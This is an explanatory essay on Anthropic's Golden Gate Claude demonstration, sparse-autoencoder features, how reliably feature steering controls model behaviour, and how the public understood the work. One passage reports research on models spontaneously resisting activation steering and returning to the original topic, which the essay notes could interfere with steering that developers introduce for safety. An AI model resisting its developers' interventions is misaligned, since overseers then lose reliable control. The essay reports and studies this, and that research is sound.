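Templeton and colleagues also call the Bryant example "somewhat cherry-picked". When they compared Sacramento with other alternatives, the method sometimes found features broadly related to trivia questions or places. On some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps, perhaps because most of the computation happened before or after the middle layer.

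Researchers still use ablation as a causal test. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) applies it to the reasoning that models write before answering, to find out whether the model uses the concepts active in that text.

### Whether the features belong to the model

If removing a feature changes the model's answer, the answer depends on something that the feature's direction carries. But the model's own computation may not be divided into the same features. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes sparse autoencoder (SAE) features as entries in a dictionary that researchers fit afterwards, rather than as native components of the model.

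The size of the dictionary affects which features researchers find. Templeton and colleagues report that a San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary splits into two in the next and eleven in the largest. Even the largest has no single feature for everything to do with the Golden Gate Bridge. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features are the one amplified in Golden Gate Claude and features for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases involving "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Calling any one of these the model's concept of the bridge is an oversimplification.

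*FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained from different random starting points often learn different sets of features, which makes it harder to believe that the model has a single intrinsic dictionary.

Hacking also thought biologists were right to believe in a structure inside a cell if microscopes that worked by quite different physical processes all showed it, because they were unlikely to all produce the same artefact. Different autoencoders are less independent, since they share a basic design, but it would still be reassuring if they gave consistent evidence of what a feature does.

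In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use features that respond to a single word and its variants, which are about the simplest features there are. Using published autoencoders from three families, they removed these features one at a time, measured the change in the model's score for the word, and compared it with the effect of removing other features of similar strength. Removing the word's own feature lowered the score significantly more in 178 of 208 combinations of model, layer and autoencoder. So these features generally carry something the model uses.

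However, the effects were often small. For features that respond to proper nouns, perhaps the closest match to the bridge feature, the score fell by 0.07 on average, which reduces the odds of the word by about 7 per cent. Only 13 per cent of these features changed the score by more than 0.1, compared with 58 per cent of the features that respond to numbers.

The results also differed between autoencoder families on how far a model depends on such features. When researchers removed a feature found by a LlamaScope autoencoder, the word's rank among the predictions they could read off at that layer stayed within twice its earlier value for 96 to 98 per cent of features, as if other features were compensating. For most autoencoders in the GemmaScope and BatchTopK families, the figure was between 62 and 71 per cent. The gap may partly reflect differences between the models, because the LlamaScope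 autoencoders were for Llama and DeepSeek models and the others were for Google's Gemma models.

A fairer comparison matched 627 pairs of features by word on the same two Gemma models. Removing a BatchTopK feature disrupted later layers more than removing its GemmaScope counterpart. Cho and colleagues therefore advise researchers to repeat their causal tests whenever they switch autoencoder families. They expect more complex features to be at least as unstable, though they did not test any.

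Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature is more complex, and it comes from a single dictionary. A second dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet might have split the feature, merged it with something else or given it a different role, but nobody outside Anthropic could train one to check.

### From one feature to the workings of the model

Even perfect evidence for the bridge feature would cover only one of about 12 million active features in the same dictionary. If only one in a hundred were as clear as the bridge, the team would still have had 120,000 good examples to choose from. The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper was among those who criticised the paper's reliance on selected examples.

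Templeton and colleagues compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each, then used it to predict how active that feature or neuron would be on new text. On average, the features were significantly more interpretable by this test. In a separate comparison, random features scored higher for specificity than neurons in the preceding layer. The team also checked whether the features merely duplicated individual neurons. For 82 per cent of a random sample of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. These results support the claim that features are usually easier to interpret than neurons, but they do not establish that the features together explain what the model does.

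Steering cannot establish that either, because the procedure adds the error term back in, so the model can still use information that nobody has explained. Golden Gate Claude might have relied on that information to give sensible quantities of flour and sugar. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) proposes a framework for certifying autoencoders that gives the later layers only the reconstruction. If the model's predictions then stayed the same, the dictionary would have captured what those layers needed. That would be much better evidence that researchers understand the model than Golden Gate Claude's talk about the bridge, though they would still have to interpret the features correctly.

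Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they are far from this. They say they lack "rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations". The autoencoder is trained to minimise a quantity that is only a proxy for interpretability, and there is no correct answer to compare the result with. They studied only one layer and suspect that models spread many features across several. They think they are quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all in every layer with their current methods would take much more computing power than training Claude 3 Sonnet did.

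Given this evidence, Anthropic can fairly say it is "more confident" that it is beginning to understand how language models work. The bridge experiment can't support the stronger claim that the features are a faithful part of how the model represents the world, though the addition and Bryant experiments give that claim some support. The researchers also warned that a feature might affect behaviour in ways its activation pattern doesn't suggest, but said in May 2024 that they had not yet seen this happen.

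## How reliably feature steering controls behaviour

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024), by Esin Durmus and colleagues, was the first systematic test of steering after the Golden Gate demonstration. Some features changed Claude's answers in ways their activation patterns did not suggest, including on subjects with no obvious connection to their labels.

Golden Gate Claude showed that steering can influence a model, but control requires more. Developers need to be able to produce the change they intend, predict roughly how large it will be, and leave the rest of the model's behaviour mostly unchanged. Steering should also work at least as well as simpler methods, the simplest usually being an instruction in the prompt. Golden Gate Claude wasn't designed to meet this standard, and putting a gallon of seawater in a pretzel recipe was part of the joke. But the standard matters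 if the same technique is used to make models safer, as Anthropic had suggested it might be.

### Twenty-nine features at nine strengths

Durmus and colleagues chose 29 features learned from Claude 3 Sonnet. Most concerned age, gender, race, disability or politics, though the list also includes Asian food and American history. They steered the model with each feature in turn, using steering factors from −20 to 20. To see whether steering had damaged the model, they tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, and PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research. They sampled ten answers to each question, which left some noise in the results.

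Accuracy on MMLU was highest at steering factors between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. Results on PubMedQA were similar.

In one example from *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked Claude to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" while raising the steering factor on a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". Without steering, Claude offered six endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At a factor of 5, it gave one ending, with "she", and commented on nursing as a historically female profession. At 12, it no longer mentioned the nurse and instead discussed the number of women who teach in elementary schools.

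Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature at ten times its training maximum, but that strength can't be placed on the October study's scale with any confidence. Neither the study nor its appendix defines the unit of steering factor. If one unit equals one training maximum, the clamp was well outside the usable range. This reading is plausible because Anthropic refers readers to the May paper for the details, and that paper measures strength in multiples of the maximum. However, the October study describes adding a constant amount of the feature instead of clamping it.

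The range from −5 to 5 is also weak evidence of control by itself. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that a feature might leave a model's test scores intact because it has little effect on anything. Anthropic's other tests show that at least some of the 29 features did affect the model within that range, though not always as expected.

### Effects that the labels did not predict

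The team tested for social bias with the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which measures how far a model's answers follow stereotypes about nine kinds of social group. They also gave Claude multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

Raising the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased Claude's gender bias score by 10 per cent. It also increased the age bias score by 13 per cent, even though the feature is not necessarily active in text about age bias. A developer who trusted the label might have turned the feature up to make the model fairer. Anthropic explains that the label describes the text on which the feature is active, not which way the feature will push the model's answers.

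Some political features behaved more intuitively. Over the same range of factors, a feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent, and a feature for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47 per cent. Both figures seem to be percentage points, since Anthropic describes a fall from 25 per cent to almost nothing as a fall of 25 per cent. A political neutrality feature raised the anti-abortion share from 32 to 50 per cent, an even split.

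The anti-abortion feature increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while the immigration feature increased it by only 3.9. According to Durmus and colleagues, the immigration feature is active on the idea that foreigners take jobs from native workers, so one would expect it to affect these answers strongly. The anti-abortion feature doesn't appear to be active in text about immigration at all. Anthropic suggests that the model may represent the two subjects in correlated ways. Many people who oppose abortion also favour less immigration, and a model trained on their writing could have learned the association. Even so, a developer who used the anti-abortion feature to change answers on one subject would have changed them on both.

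The most encouraging result came from two features labelled "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance". Raising either one tended to reduce bias in all nine BBQ categories. Raising the second to a factor of 5 cut the overall bias score by about 3 per cent, the age score by 17 per cent and the disability score by 7 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on the benchmark. Raising the first reduced accuracy slightly. The team singled out these two features after seeing the results for all 29, so new questions would test them better, although chance alone would be unlikely to produce improvements in every category.

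Anthropic concluded that steering "may not yet be a reliable way" to make targeted changes. It also listed weaknesses in its study: multiple-choice questions capture only a narrow part of a model's behaviour, 29 features are a tiny sample of millions, and the team steered the model while it read the question as well as while it answered. Steering it only while it answered might have had cleaner effects.

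### Steering against a written instruction

The appendix includes a small comparison with prompting. The team wrote five prompts on abortion and five on immigration, ranging from strong support to strong opposition, and tested each on both subjects. Claude gave anti-abortion answers 12.8 per cent of the time when told that it generally supported abortion rights, and 83 per cent of the time when told that it generally opposed abortion. No single feature produced as large a change. But the prompts had side effects too, as anti-immigration answers rose from 16.3 per cent with the first of these prompts to 51.45 per cent with the second.

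Dividing the change in immigration answers by the change in abortion answers gives a rough measure of how much each method spilled over:

mild prompts: (51.45 − 16.3) / (83.0 − 12.8) = 0.50

anti-abortion feature: 21.6 / 50 = 0.43

The two strongly worded abortion prompts give a ratio of only 0.14, because they moved immigration answers by just 7.6 points. Oddly, the strongly anti-abortion prompt also produced fewer anti-abortion answers (68.05 per cent) than the milder one. Anthropic called prompting and steering comparable on this evidence and warned that the experiments were limited. If the two are comparable, prompting is the better choice for most purposes, because it takes only a few sentences, while steering requires training an autoencoder first.

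Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made the comparison on a much larger scale and got a less flattering result for steering. They used two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with autoencoders that Google had published for them. At each of two layers per model, they took 500 concepts from the feature labels on Neuronpedia. The models had to carry out ordinary instructions while working the concept into the answer. Another language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the researchers combined the marks with a harmonic mean:

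score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A zero on any mark makes the whole score zero. If a judge gave Golden Gate Claude's pretzel recipe 2 for mentioning the bridge, 1 for being a usable recipe and 2 for fluency, it would score 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A page that only repeated the word "bridge" would score zero, however prominent the concept. The benchmark is a reasonable test of control because it penalises methods that get their effect by ruining the answer.

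Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept on half of the instructions, then scored the best one on the other half. Prompting averaged 0.894 and autoencoder features 0.165. Prompting also won 94.5 per cent of the concept-by-concept comparisons, with ties counting as half a win. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights, averaged 0.615.

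The features did worse than even the older method of subtracting average activations, which scored 0.239. That method had mostly done worse than features in Templeton and colleagues' small comparison on Claude, where it had only a few examples. Wu and colleagues supplied 72 examples with each concept and 72 without, which is still a small number and one that a language model can write cheaply.

One reason to be cautious about the benchmark is that its models are small. Another is that Wu and colleagues attribute part of the autoencoders' poor performance to the Neuronpedia labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. A feature with a bad label will look useless in a test of whether it produces what the label describes. Developers who search for a feature by its label would have the same problem, though.

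In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations did better than classifiers built from autoencoder features, and the team decided to give this line of research lower priority. The task was detection, so the result bears more on how useful features are than on how well they control behaviour. As in AxBench, though, researchers already knew which concept they wanted and could collect labelled examples of it, which gives an advantage to methods that learn from those examples. Defenders of autoencoders see more promise in cases where nobody has thought of the concept yet, or where no labelled data would isolate it.

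### Choosing features by what they do

The main reply to AxBench is that it steered with the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that detect something in the text a model reads from features that affect what it writes. Steering with a feature that is active on the word "primary" had no useful effect at moderate strengths. At a high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering with a feature that promotes the word "hair" produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Very few features were good at both detecting and producing their concept.

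To find the second kind, Arad and colleagues amplify a feature while the model processes a neutral phrase, "In my experience,". They then check whether this makes the words that the feature's direction promotes more likely. The check takes one run of the model per feature and no labelled data. When they repeated the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B using only features that passed, the scores improved considerably.

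| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (Wu and colleagues) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of averages (Wu and colleagues) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder features (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, unfiltered (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features, best filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

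Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true relative to the scores that Wu and colleagues published. However, their own unfiltered runs scored much higher than those, possibly because they drew different instructions or because the judge's scores are unstable. The filter multiplied the score from their own runs by about 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at the other. The filtered averages also cover only the features that passed. A developer who needs a discarded concept can't use those features to steer towards it, but can ask for any concept in a prompt.

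Arad and colleagues' filter selects features that promote particular words, and a direction of that kind was one of the rival explanations for Golden Gate Claude. Selecting such features makes sense for controlling output, but it means that a feature can steer well even if researchers can learn little from it about the model's reasoning.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also improved the labels. They ran posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, through Gemma 2 9B and matched features to the tags users had given them, such as "baseball". They kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum and chose a separate strength for each feature. On several forums, the features came close to the LoRA score in AxBench but still scored below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen think the comparison with prompting is a little unfair, because developers train these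 models to follow instructions. They still call steering an exercise in "controlled damage" that is less useful in a product than in research.

Researchers often steer with the few features whose activity correlates most closely with a behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that this is a suboptimal way to choose features, and that features pointing in similar directions tend to steer about equally well, so it may help to include them too. Its method takes advantage of the way features split in larger dictionaries.

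These replies make it hard to argue that autoencoder features are useless for steering. They also suggest that good results require searching through candidate features and testing each one's effect. The best published scores on this benchmark are still about half of what prompting achieves.

### Finding a strength that works

Even with a suitable feature, someone has to decide how strongly to amplify it. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with a different landmark. David Louapre, of the AI company Hugging Face, used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a feature from its fifteenth layer that was clearly active on mentions of the Eiffel Tower.

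His first attempts, on Neuronpedia, were frustrating because a steering strength that worked for one question failed for another. When he asked the model who it was, it claimed to be a large metal structure at a strength of 8, as he wanted, but produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When he asked for ideas for starting a business, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 produced a clear mention of the tower.

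Louapre then systematically tested a range of strengths, using AxBench's three scores. Mentions of the tower increased only at about the point where fluency and instruction-following began to collapse. The best strength was around half the typical length of the model's activations at that layer, or about twice the feature's maximum in the training data. At that strength, he compared the steered model with an unsteered one prompted to mention the tower in every answer. Across 400 instructions, the steered model scored 0.44 overall and the prompted one scored 1.67.

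He improved on this. Clamping the feature produced more mentions of the tower than adding a constant amount, without further harm to the answers. Wu and colleagues, however, had found clamping less effective on Gemma. Penalising repeated words and making word choice less random improved fluency. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features across four layers was only marginally better than steering one. Answers to about a fifth of the prompts still scored zero on at least one measure.

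Claude still wrote coherent sentences when Anthropic clamped the bridge feature to ten times its maximum, while Louapre's model almost always broke down at steering strengths above 20, about four times the Eiffel Tower feature's maximum of 4.77. He could not explain the difference. Claude 3 Sonnet may simply be more robust, or multiples of a feature's maximum may be a poor unit for comparing models. Activations at layer 15 of Llama have a typical length of about 15, so a push of ten times the Eiffel Tower feature's maximum, or 47.7, would be about three times as long as the activation. If the bridge feature's maximum was small relative to the length of Claude's activations, the same multiple would have been a much gentler push. Outsiders can't check this without knowing how long Claude's activations are.

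Ronge and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 8B, but with other autoencoders, to test whether Anthropic's results held elsewhere. They reproduced the basic effect when they raised a coffee feature by a coefficient of 2, and the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. In their examples, a sadness feature needed a coefficient of 10 and a feature for hypothetical phrases needed 15. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to make the model behave chaotically in early layers and had little influence in late ones.

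Ronge and colleagues also found labels that would mislead a developer. One feature in a late layer was labelled "references to coffee", but it was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers turned it down and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote about a casket instead of a coffin. They give a handful of examples and don't estimate how common such features are. They argue that a few failures this easy to find are enough to worry about if anyone intends to rely on steering for safety.

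*Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured how many features respond too little to steering. It first selected features that were more often active on a task than on neutral text, then discarded those with almost no effect on the model's output. In a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7 per cent of the remaining features at layer 20 and 46 per cent at layer 36 still did not respond sufficiently at any strength tested. This suggests that later layers generally need stronger steering. However, Arad and colleagues found that features with a direct effect on output are mostly in later layers. A developer might therefore find more suitable features there but have to steer them more strongly.

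*Open Concept Steering*, an open-source library inspired by Golden Gate Claude, supplies ready-made autoencoders and features for steering other models. The software is easier to share than a reliable steering strength. Louapre's two questions illustrate that a strength that works for one prompt may fail on the next, even with the same model and feature.

### Models that return to the question

Louapre tried to make his model change the subject. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a steered model returns to the original subject. They asked five open models to explain 38 everyday and technical topics, such as how to calculate a probability, while amplifying a random feature unrelated to the question. For each feature, they looked for a strength at which the model's first attempt would average 30 out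 of 100 for relevance. Another language model then checked the responses for places where the steered model openly restarted its answer, and scored each attempt.

In one case, steering Llama 3.3 70B with a feature for body positions led it to answer the probability question with material about standing, sitting and lying. The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation while still being steered. The relevance score rose from 0 to 75, though the second attempt still contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

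Such recoveries were uncommon. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered responses and improved its answer in 3.8 per cent. The four smaller models improved theirs in less than 1 per cent. None of the models restarted in nearly 8,000 unsteered responses. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it misses any response that returned to the question without one. McKenzie and colleagues can't say whether Llama 3.3 70B recovered more often because of its size, its design or its training.

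A model that recovers may be reacting to the irrelevant text it has just written rather than detecting the interference in its activations. To test this, the researchers gave an unsteered model an answer that had already gone off topic. It corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, more often than the steered model did, so the decision to start again seems to depend largely on the text. The effect of a correction on later text is harder to explain this way. Under the same steering, the model stayed on topic better after a spontaneous correction than after an equally long on-topic passage supplied by the researchers.

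At 3.8 per cent, resistance would be a minor nuisance to a developer, much less of a problem than a badly chosen feature. But when McKenzie and colleagues added a single sentence telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the model recovered in 14.8 per cent of responses. Such resistance might help protect a model against someone tampering with its activations, but it would also interfere with steering that a developer had introduced for safety. Because the prompt can change how often a model resists, the effect of a feature at a given strength depends partly on the prompt, which users help to write in most products.

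## What the public learned from the demonstration

In *Google Eats Rocks, a Win for A.I. Interpretability and Safety Vibe Check*, an episode of the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, Roose and Newton (2024) asked Josh Batson, a co-author of the paper, about the internal discussion behind the release of Golden Gate Claude in May 2024. Batson said the team "thought that it was a good way to make the research really tangible". It is therefore reasonable to judge the chatbot as science communication. Anthropic had not promised visitors a dependable way to control the model, and they were not looking for one.

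Science communication can succeed on one of three measures and fail on another. Attention is how many people notice the research and take an interest in it. Correct understanding is how accurate their beliefs about it are. Warranted confidence is how closely their trust in the research, and in the technology it concerns, matches the evidence. For example, millions of people watched the train hit the flask in 1984, but hardly any of them would have known that the missing rails might matter.

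### Who noticed, and how they reacted

Much of the news coverage that week was about the paper rather than the chatbot. VentureBeat, a technology news site, published its report on 21 May, two days before the chatbot opened. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) came out the day after it opened and mentions the bridge feature, but not that the public could talk to the altered model. Kevin Roose also covered the research for the New York Times. The Indian reprint of his article, Deccan Herald's *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious*, does not mention the bridge.

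The people who wrote about the chatbot itself were mostly programmers, AI researchers and technology journalists. Willison called it "absurdly fun and weird", and Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, called it "hilarious". According to Plushcap, which catalogues company blog posts, the announcement received 169 points on Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. This is a crude measure of interest, since readers can vote for a link without trying the chatbot. Anthropic did not say in its announcement or later update how many people had talked to Golden Gate Claude.

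Some of the interest came before the release. Mowshowitz (2024), in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, collected reactions from social media, including a complaint from the pseudonymous poster Roon that every minute without access to the bridge model was "a minute wasted". Roose recalled on *Hard Fork* that people were already having fun with the example online when Anthropic put the model on its website. This demand might help explain why the chatbot followed the paper so quickly, though Batson did not say that it did.

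Many users were charmed. Roose found the chatbot "delightful" because it was so unlike his other experiences with AI. His favourite screenshots included a recipe for spaghetti and meatballs that listed the Golden Gate Bridge among the ingredients, "for incredible views". Batson mentioned that, when asked for a program to load a file, the model wrote code that opened goldengatebridge.txt. Jonathan Mannhart, a user quoted by Mowshowitz, thought a model enthusiastic about one subject could be a good teacher if the student could choose the subject.

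Mowshowitz reported that some people found it "a little disturbing to tie Claude up in knots like this", though he did not name them or say how many there were. Roose enjoyed the chatbot but compared the alteration to giving the model a neurosis. He described a screenshot in which the model, asked about the Rwandan genocide, placed it in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1937 and then marked its own statement as false. Both hosts described exchanges like this as a struggle against an intrusive thought.

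Batson explained the behaviour by saying that the model continually reads what it has written so far, and that the rest of the network can respond to a mistake the bridge feature has introduced. His explanation did not refer to distress. Anthropic had set the feature high enough that the bridge kept coming up, but not so high that the model would only repeat the word "bridge". This accounts for the conflict in the text but does not settle whether the model experienced anything, which visitors could not have found out from the chat page either.

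Mowshowitz noted that the researchers were also unnerved by one of their own experiments, in which they amplified a feature for slurs and Claude alternated between using slurs and condemning itself for doing so. The experiment appears in the paper, but Anthropic did not offer the public a version of it.

*Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic*, a blog post from UCSF's Neuro AI Lab, took the clinical comparison further. The lab collected answers from Golden Gate Claude, presented them to Claude 3 Opus as an interview between a neurologist and a patient with dementia, and asked for a diagnosis. Opus listed symptoms such as confabulation and perseveration, and suggested two forms of dementia. This is weak evidence of any deeper resemblance, because the lab chose the examples and had already told Opus that the patient had dementia. The lab's more serious worry was that a company could misuse steering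 to make a model favour a particular politician without users knowing.

### What users could work out for themselves

Talking to the model taught some people about the side effects of steering. One user, Jskf, told Mannhart that the alteration broke the model too much, because the model misread questions as well as changing the subject. Jskf wanted a slider to adjust the clamped value. The observation was a good one, and it came five months before Durmus and colleagues published their measurements of the damage that strong steering does to a model's accuracy.

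An exchange on Pantsbuild, an online chat for software developers, shows in more detail how one person learned by trial and error. A developer followed a colleague's link but missed the bridge logo at the side of the page, and concluded that the model looked like regular Claude. The developer later reported that the model had failed to understand an offer to pass on a message. On a second attempt, it made the same mistake and quickly moved on to the bridge. On a third, it stayed on the subject longer before returning to the bridge.

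A person who tried the demonstration a few times could learn that the effect was strong, that it varied between replies and that it interfered with comprehension. They depended on the company's explanations and on journalists for everything else.

### How the wording changed

Anthropic's announcement accurately describes the clamp as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations, but the effects of such changes on behaviour may be less precise. In the October 2024 tests, raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" also increased age bias. A reader of the announcement could easily assume that the effects on behaviour would be as precise as the change itself. Anthropic encouraged that hope in its undated interpretability info sheet, writing that researchers might in future change the way a model behaves "in a very precise way".

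In the announcement, Anthropic put the word "mind" in quotation marks and said only that its researchers had begun to map the model's inner workings. Readers had to follow a link to the paper to learn its main caveats, including that the team had probably missed many features and had no rigorous way to check the ones it found. The company's plain-language summary had a bolder title, "Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model", which didn't put "mind" in quotation marks or indicate that the map was incomplete.

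Journalists picked up the language of that title. Axios ran a headline about scientists who "map a language model's brain", although the article's first sentence says they mapped "portions" of it. The article also quotes the researchers, who admitted they had no estimate of the total number of features and wondered whether that was "even the right frame". Roose introduced the research on *Hard Fork* by saying Anthropic had "basically mapped the mind" of Claude 3.

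This simplification is misleading because it hides how many features were missing. Later in the same interview, Roose mentioned that Chris Olah, who led the research, considered the roughly 10 million features in use a small fraction of the total, which could be in the hundreds of millions or even billions. The team would have found 10% of the features if there were 100 million, and 1% if there were a billion. People who only saw a headline about a map of the brain missed this correction.

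Lee gave his readers a much better simplification. He wrote that Anthropic had added a Golden Gate Bridge feature vector (the feature's direction) to Claude's internal representation of every word. The formula for clamping, x′ = x + (c − a)d, does add a multiple of this vector. Lee left out that the addition happens at one layer, that the model works with tokens rather than whole words, and that the amount added depends on how active the feature already is, but these omissions wouldn't mislead a reader. Someone who knew only Lee's sentence could correctly predict that the bridge would come up on any topic, and that Anthropic could restore the ordinary model if it stopped adding the vector. Lee made a small mistake in placing the chatbot in the first 24 hours after the paper's release.

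Some reporters also exaggerated how new the work was. VentureBeat reported that researchers had glimpsed the inner workings of an AI mind "for the first time", but later in the article noted that Anthropic had already applied the method to a small model the previous autumn. Roose was more careful in his newspaper article. He wrote that other researchers had found similar patterns in small and medium-sized models, and that Anthropic's team was among the first to study a full-sized one.

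Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought this confusion about novelty explained much of the argument over the paper. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, he said much of the excitement seemed to come from people who had never come across steering. Critics who dismissed the paper as steering with extra steps were responding to that popular impression, while the researchers mainly wanted to show that their autoencoders worked on a large model and found meaningful features. Nanda knew of no one who had steered a larger model, but considered this a difference of degree. The chatbot probably made the confusion worse, because it showed visitors the steering, which was the older part of the work, but not the dictionary of features, where the team had made its advance.

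Timescales changed in the retelling too. Roose quoted Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, as saying that understanding how models work would help people build better tools for controlling them. Andreas gave no date in that quotation. GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* cited him for the hope that companies "will soon have much more control over their creations". Readers of that version would have expected rapid progress.

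### Confidence, and who was entitled to it

Roose told Batson that the research loosened "a little knot in my chest". In 2023 he had had a disturbing conversation with Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot, and what worried him most afterwards was that nobody at Microsoft could explain it. Anthropic's work made him think that such explanations might be getting closer. Later in the episode, he said that his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was roughly unchanged. It was reasonable for him to feel slightly more hopeful, given the evidence that researchers had begun to interpret parts of a commercial model.

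Other statements invited more confidence than the evidence supported. Batson compared clamping to an electric shock that makes a muscle twitch, which explains well how it differs from instructing the model. He then said that the feature "is where the Golden Gate Bridge sits", and that the team knew this because the amplified model thought it was the bridge, but amplification alone could not establish this. Roose's newspaper article ended with Olah's suggestion that even a partial view inside AI systems could make companies, regulators and the public more confident that people can control them. Olah had cautioned in the same article that interpretability was far from solved, and later steering tests did not support much confidence in control.

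By then, a House of Lords inquiry into large language models had already received a far stronger claim from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The firm's *written evidence on Large Language Models* argues for open-source AI, partly because it frees academic researchers from the restrictions of commercial platforms. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, the firm acknowledged that AI safety advocates often point to the "black box" nature of AI models, but claimed that recent advances had "resolved this issue" and so ensured the integrity of open-source models.

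The claim was false. Even the later May 2024 paper covered only one layer of one model and did not find all its features. A developer applying the method to an open-source model would have to train a new autoencoder for it, so progress on Claude could not have ensured the integrity of anything else.

Stephen Casper, who had criticised the paper's reliance on selected examples, cited the submission as an example of the harm Anthropic's publicity could do. He also pointed to a viral October 2023 thread about the company's earlier paper, in which a social media user announced that the hard problem of interpretability had been solved and that safe superintelligence was now certain. More broadly, Casper suspected that Anthropic's interpretability work might be safety-washing, or presenting research as a contribution to safety mainly for the reputation it brings.

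Nanda blamed the investor. He said the right conclusion was that the firm had told "bald faced lies to major governments", not that Anthropic's hype had misled it. Mowshowitz also called the statement a lie and a fraud, but he thought Anthropic's overall presentation had made it easier for people to draw exaggerated conclusions, even though Olah and other researchers were careful in their own comments.

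Nanda has the stronger argument about responsibility. The quoted sentence does not mention Anthropic or any particular research, and the company's October 2023 paper was about a one-layer toy model, which could not fairly be described as a solution for AI in general. It is harder to establish whether the firm knew that its claim was false. An organisation with an interest in lighter regulation might have relied on enthusiastic headlines without reading further. In that case, Anthropic's publicity would have made a bad argument easier to construct, even if it did not cause anyone to make it.

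Golden Gate Claude cannot have influenced the submission, because SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) is dated 5 February, more than three months before the chatbot opened. The submission is evidence that, when Anthropic released the demonstration, there was already a risk that a policymaker would hear that researchers can change a model from the inside and conclude that the researchers understand it. It does not show whether anyone drew that conclusion from the chatbot.

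### Why an explanation about features might persuade too easily

Psychologists have studied a similar risk with explanations that mention the brain. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil, Goodstein and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a circular one. Some explanations also included a statement about the brain that was irrelevant to the reasoning. People without training in neuroscience found explanations more satisfying with such a statement, especially when the explanation was circular. Students taking a neuroscience course were also affected, but experts were not.

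In a later study, *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, Fernandez-Duque, Evans, Christian and colleagues (2015) again found this effect with written information, but adding pictures of brains made no further difference. In *On the (Non)persuasive Power of a Brain Image*, Michael, Newman, Vuorre and colleagues (2013) ran ten replications of a separate study on brain pictures, with nearly 2,000 participants, and found that the pictures had little or no effect on whether people agreed with an article's conclusion. A vivid image may therefore persuade people less than a technical explanation does.

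Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), in *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure*, found the same effect in sciences other than neuroscience. People preferred explanations that included irrelevant information from a more basic science. Explaining a chatbot's behaviour by its features similarly refers to smaller parts inside the model. "Claude keeps mentioning the bridge because its bridge feature is turned up" sounds informative, but to someone who does not know how researchers identified the feature, it means little more than that something in Claude makes it mention the bridge.

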